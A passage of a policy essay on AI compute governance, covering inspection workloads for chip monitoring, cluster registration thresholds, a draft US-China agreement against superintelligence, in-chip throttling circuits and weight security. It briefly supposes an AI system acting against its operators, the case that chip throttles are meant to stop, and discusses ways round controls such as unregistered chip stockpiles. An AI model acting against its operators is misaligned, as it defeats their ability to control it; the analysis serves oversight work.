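Here C is the number of chips, a is the FLOP each can complete in a day, and H is the run size the rule limits. The 885 combines the 90% target with a 95% chance that a chip used in the run recorded it during a thirty-day period. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a chip's record proves nothing until the run has passed H.

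The table applies the formula to 15 million H100s, about the world's total AI computing power in January 2026. It uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

| Training run to catch | Size (FLOP) | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,300 | 3 |
| GPT-4, with the original methods | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 55,000 | 55 |
| GPT-4's level after four years, at 3× a year | 2.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 million | 4,400 |
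| GPT-4's level after four years, at 6× a year | 1.6 × 10²² | 71 million | 71,000 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. A much smaller agency could police training runs of GPT-4's original size. Keeping everyone below GPT-4's level of ability for four years would take almost 16 times as many inspectors as the nuclear agency had in the slower case, and nearly five visits a year to every chip in the faster case. Both figures would rise if the number of chips grew.

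### Registering clusters, and the strictest proposal

Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a single chip. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A registration threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would still hold back frontier training on hardware of any age, since 10,000 H100s would need four years for a training run of Grok 4's size. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI modelling study, finds that cluster thresholds alone leave a gap and recommends adding chip tracking and limits on memory.

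The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues sets its threshold far lower because it is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement and seek to bring in every other country.

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
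| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit |

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their chips, links and locations. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. This rule would cover the A100s that cloud companies are now retiring.

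Scher and colleagues argue that searching for old chips is worthwhile even if new chips soon greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because each side would suspect the other of hiding chips. Governments would have to search sales records, investigate smuggling, monitor power use and protect whistleblowers.

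Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, that many take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. The agreement would stop frontier training. It is also the only hardware proposal here that restricts biological design models, though it allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology. ESM3 and Evo 2 each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The agreement would restrict smaller design models less, because 16 H100s running at the same speed would need only about ten weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, the reporting threshold for biological models in the 2023 US order.

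People could still run existing models. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s does not exceed the limit, so nobody would have to register it, yet by the earlier estimate it could run Kimi K2.6 in about 2,200 conversations at once. Scher and colleagues write that if someone had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm when run, the controls would have to extend to inference and become more invasive.

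Better training methods would also weaken the cluster limit. If they improved threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years, and to a single RTX 4090 gaming card after about three and a half. If they improved sixfold a year, it would have to fall that far in just over two years. The draft therefore bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on better training methods. Governments would verify the ban partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. The research ban is probably the most intrusive part of the agreement, but the hardware limits would not last without it. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they propose building up to it in stages.

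### Mechanisms built into chips

Controls inside the chip could replace some of these inspections. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) use a simulated A100 to test circuits that slow a chip while it is running. Several of them act on the L2 cache, a small, fast memory between the processing units and the main memory. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond cut the speed of writing answers by 80% but hardly affected the reading of prompts. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size mainly slowed the reading of prompts instead. The changes take full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second, and the extra circuitry is negligible compared with the rest of the chip.

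The circuits could limit training or inference, but someone still has to decide when to use them. Ma and Forzani mainly have in mind an AI system that acts against its operators, and they leave detecting such behaviour to other research. Manufacturers would also have to build the circuits into new chips, so the A100s and H100s already in use would not have them.

Such chips could take a long time to dominate the stock. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study of secure chips, expect two to five years of development before monitoring mechanisms could resist a capable state. Replacing the chips in use might then take four years, though they think retrofitting could take one or two if governments already knew where the chips were. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the uncovered stock would grow about sixfold during two years of development. Once every new chip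 had the mechanism, uncovered chips would supply 40% of total computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. That decline could be enough if the control's aim is relative. An absolute aim depends on the number of uncovered chips, which would have fallen only through wear and retrofitting.

Aarne and Petrie, in their plan for hardware guarantees, list stockpiles of chips without the device as one of the main ways around the system. They add that the stockpiles matter only if the aim is a rule for everyone. Two governments that only want assurance about each other's declared data centres can get it from the chips inside them.

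Rival countries would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and that the chip would lock if the two disagreed. This might raise the cost of the security parts from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they consider tolerable. They also suggest inspecting a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors checked one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a sabotaged batch of a thousand. Sampling is therefore useful against a plan to corrupt many chips for a large training run, but much less useful against the theft of a model, which may take only one compromised device.

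### Measures that do not depend on hardware

Keeping a model's weights secret works regardless of the age of the hardware that could run it, and is the most useful measure against the misuse of closed models for cyberattacks or biological advice. Keeping training methods secret would also slow developers trying to catch up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists both kinds of security among its open research questions.

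Security cannot protect weights the developer chooses to publish. Barnett and Scher expect light regulation to lead to the open release of highly capable models, which they think would drastically increase the risk from malicious users. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that the benefits of frontier open models probably outweigh the additional risks for now, but that this could change. A ban on publishing weights would take useful tools from many researchers and companies, and would not affect models already in circulation.

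Checks on cloud customers also cover both old and new chips. A provider can verify who is renting and whether the customer works for a restricted organisation. This reaches people who rent large amounts of computing, but not those who own their chips. It also means more paperwork and less privacy for honest customers. Chatham House recommends combining such checks with training thresholds and limits on who can query advanced models, because getting round all three is harder than getting round one. It warns that rules made country by country leave gaps between jurisdictions.

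Ball would regulate companies rather than models or chips. Government-authorised private bodies would certify frontier developers that volunteered, and in return those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The standards could cover everything a company trains, on any hardware, but a small group with old chips would have no reason to join. Ball accepts such gaps because he considers absolute control over AI development unattainable and arguably undesirable. He values oversight of the frontier partly because it gives early warning.

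Preparing defences is the one measure that still helps after a dangerous model has spread. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on it because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may have a period of advantage even where defence eventually wins. Neither paper measures the size of these effects, which probably differs between dangers. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which may be long enough to fix some software flaws but far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

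### What wider control costs

A lower threshold covers more people who pose no danger. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit at that level would affect few individuals, though many universities and small companies would have to register. A limit of one gaming card would cover millions of ordinary people's computers. Shavit calls the surveillance this would require highly unacceptable, and Scher and colleagues doubt that it would work. Ball points out that fixed limits on training computation also eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

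The broadest objection is that nobody can separate AI from the rest of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's argument that governing AI hardware would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers at best unrealistic. His argument is strong for gaming cards and small clusters, but weaker for sites with 10,000 H100s, which draw more than ten megawatts and are hard to hide.

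Export controls can also encourage other countries to make their own chips. Chatham House cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone, and DeepSeek's efficient models as responses to American restrictions. It also says that unpredictable US policy is driving allies to invest in their own AI industries. Phillips-Robins and Tan's peg would reduce this effect by letting American companies compete with Huawei, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it would support domestic chips anyway. Scher and colleagues' agreement deals with foreign production more directly, by monitoring chip factories in every member country.

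The stricter schemes require owners to reveal secrets. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would see the code and data for every training run above 10²² FLOP. Shavit would instead have owners submit hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal nothing about the contents, and let inspectors test the originals on an isolated computer that both sides trust, but nobody has yet found a provably secure way to run this test. Shavit also warns that extremely strict verification may make countries less likely to comply. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that an unrestricted race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

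### Matching the control to the aim

The table lists the minimum control that could plausibly meet each aim. Where no limit on chips would be enough, it lists the most promising alternative.

| Aim | Least control that could meet it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve a large American lead in computing power | A cap on total exports, old chips included, with checks on rented computing | Poor estimates of China's stock |
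| Prevent unapproved frontier training runs | Registration of clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, backed by chip tracking | Unregistered Hopper chips |
| Keep everyone below a fixed level, such as GPT-4's | A register of all data-centre chips and a cluster limit on speed and memory that falls as methods improve | Lasts only a few years without limits on research |
| Prevent superintelligence for decades | Something close to Scher and colleagues' full agreement | No political will, and very intrusive |
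| Prevent dangerous biological design models | Limits on training data and checks on DNA orders; chip limits would have to cover very small clusters | Laboratories or suppliers that do not take part |
| Prevent misuse of closed models | Security for the weights and checks on users | Theft or later publication |
| Limit harm from published models | Defensive preparation | Some attacks may be too hard to defend against |
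| Keep AI out of drones and missiles | No control on data-centre chips; sanctions on small computers and defences against the weapons | Cheap parts are easy to obtain |
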